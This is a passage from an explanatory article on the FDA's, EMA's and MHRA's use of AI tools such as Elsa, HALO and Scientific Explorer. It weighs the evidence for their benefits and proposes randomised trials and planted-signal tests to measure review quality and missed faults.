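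The FDA has set sensible limits on the short visits. Inspectors can extend a visit if they find a problem, and complex or higher-risk sites don't qualify. The visits also don't replace inspections before a product's approval, according to King & Spalding's *FDA's New Oversight Tool* (2026). By late April the FDA had made about 46 short visits. Most led to no action, and inspectors extended some of the others. The pilot was still tiny compared with the more than 17,000 inspections the FDA carried out in fiscal 2025 (FDA, 2026).

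If the tool marks a safe site as risky, inspectors spend several days there and find little, and the agency can see the wasted time in its records. If it marks a risky site as safe, inspectors may spend a day there, see clean floors and tidy paperwork, and leave. A day is little time for a full inspection of a drug manufacturer, which has to cover at least four of six systems, such as production and laboratory controls. A fault the inspectors miss stays hidden until a later inspection, a complaint or an injury.

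Suppose the tool marks 1,000 sites as low risk and 30 of them have a serious fault, but one-day visits uncover only ten. The FDA would extend ten inspections and record the other 990 sites as compliant, including 20 with a serious fault. It plans to evaluate the pilot partly by how often inspectors extend their visits. In this example, they would extend 1% of visits, although 3% of the sites have a serious fault. The FDA also wants to use the results to improve its risk models, but a model trained on these records would be trained on 20 faulty sites labeled as compliant.

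Full inspections of randomly chosen low-risk sites would expose this problem. The agency could have inspectors write down their conclusion after one day and then finish the full inspection. This would measure both how often the tool is wrong and how much a one-day visit misses. As with the audits of benefit decisions, 149 inspections without a serious fault would rule out a fault rate of 2% or more. Even if the first 46 visits had been full inspections that found nothing wrong, they could have ruled out only fault rates above about 6%.

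If a full inspection takes five days, the extra four days at 149 sites come to about 600 days of inspectors' time. Replacing 1,000 full inspections with one-day visits saves 4,000 days, so this check would take about 15% of the time the FDA saves.

Makary argued that shorter visits increase "the net level of safety" because inspectors can reach more sites. He could well be right. Ignoring travel, five one-day visits take as long as one full inspection. If a full inspection finds every serious fault and the sites are equally risky, the short visits find more faults overall as long as each has more than a one-in-five chance of finding each fault present. With a one-in-three chance, they would find 67% more. Travel raises this threshold, especially for foreign factories. The random inspections would show whether the FDA's short visits exceed it.

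### Fewer staff and new leaders

The health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in April 2025, two months before Elsa's launch, and began rehiring some people in May. The layoffs included staff involved in drug review, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa*. Richardson and Snow note that inspectors kept their jobs but many of the people who arranged their foreign travel lost theirs. In June 2025 the FDA missed its deadline for a decision on a drug from KalVista Pharmaceuticals, and the company said the agency had cited a heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the drug in July.

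The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Some of these openings are part of an effort to rebuild, so the total doesn't show how many reviewers are missing. But new reviewers will need experienced colleagues to teach them how to judge evidence, and many of the experienced staff have left.

Elsa's main sponsors have also left, including Makary, who resigned in May 2026, Walsh, and the acting chief information officer. An AI specialist quoted in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) said it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, and the FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. The new deputy commissioner could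 publish the missing measurements.

Athni warns that in a shared system like HALO, an error may spread beyond one query. If a reviewer saves a summary with a wrong figure, for example, a colleague's search might retrieve it months later as the agency's own finding. Finding and correcting such errors could make reviews longer, and further job cuts could leave too few people to do it. Athni also worries that reviewers who rely on AI to analyse evidence will become worse at judging it themselves, as some doctors may have done with AI in colonoscopy. The article contains no evidence that either problem has occurred at the FDA. Still, the risk of errors spreading seems real enough that HALO should label AI-written text and keep it out of searches for original evidence.

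### What European and British regulators have published

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, has taken a narrower approach. Its Scientific Explorer helps staff and national regulators find precedents, such as earlier advice to companies. Users can open all the source documents, according to EMA's *Scientific Explorer frequently asked questions*. In March 2026 the agency extended the tool to information on first applications to market a medicine, according to EMA's *Artificial intelligence*.

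The tool has F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.94, according to *EMA AI Observatory 2025*, a summary by the software company IntuitionLabs. An F1 score combines the share of relevant items a tool finds with the share of its results that are relevant. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.89 would mean that the tool missed 11% of what it should have found. These scores are more informative than a count of users, but they don't show whether assessors work faster or reach better decisions. People in the wider field seem to recognise this gap. In a survey of 273 people, including regulators and patients, the accuracy and reliability of AI tools was the top research priority, according to Taylor (2026) in *Euro Roundup*.

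Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has more than halved the average time to approve a clinical trial, to 41 days, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA*. The study behind the news evaluated the first year of a policy, introduced in August 2023, of matching the depth of review to a trial's risk. Computer Weekly's *AI halves clinical trial approval times* credits AI, but the MHRA was only just introducing its AI tools when it announced the results, so they can't explain most of the improvement.

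The agency was also recovering from earlier delays, which evidence to the UK Parliament attributed to Covid, the loss of work-sharing with European regulators, and budget cuts. Future gains will be just as hard to attribute to AI. Rules that took effect in April 2026 allow a lighter review of some changes to trials, and the MHRA aimed to cut those reviews from 35 days to 14, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Legislation to speed up clinical trials comes into force* (2026).

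One of the MHRA's new tools checks manufacturing documents "in seconds instead of hours", according to a press release published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026). That saving is before subtracting the time experts then spend on the tool's results, which the release doesn't give.

| Regulator | Main AI tools | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Elsa and HALO | Individual accounts and numbers of users |
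| EMA | Scientific Explorer | Accuracy scores |
| MHRA | Search tool for common issues; manufacturing document checker | Shorter approval times that mostly predate the tools |

### What would show that reviews had improved

The FDA would need to record staff hours per review separately from the months an application spends waiting. Comparing 2024 with 2026 would mix Elsa's effect with the effects of the layoffs and leadership changes. Staff choose whether to use the tool, as at the nuclear regulator, so a randomised trial would be more reliable than comparing users with non-users. The agency could give HALO's search function to randomly chosen teams first, or randomise use of the tool across common requests such as label changes.

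Missed safety signals are much harder to count. Many emerge only after approval, and hundreds of the follow-up studies that the FDA requires from companies are behind schedule, according to *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026). AI might help find these signals sooner. Walsh said the FDA's Sentinel system, which monitors product safety, needed at least three to four weeks to produce a study, and that AI could potentially produce one in real time.

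For a quicker answer, the FDA could plant a signal, such as a cluster of liver injuries, in copies of confidential files and compare how often reviewers find it with and without Elsa. This would be safer than testing reviewers on old applications for drugs that later turned out to be dangerous, because a language model may have learned from its training data which drugs those were and would then look much better than it is. If reviewers found 80% of the signals without Elsa and 70% with it, the agency would need about 290 file readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two hours each, the 580 readings would take about 1,160 hours, which seems a small amount of work for a tool that may influence every drug approval.

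The FDA should also log each correction to Elsa's output, including the type of mistake, how long it took to find, and whether the first reviewer or someone later found it. Outsiders can supply some corrections too. *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) puts drug rejection letters first in the agency's disclosure plans. A company will quickly point out an invented study in such a letter, but these corrections won't expose mistakes in approvals.
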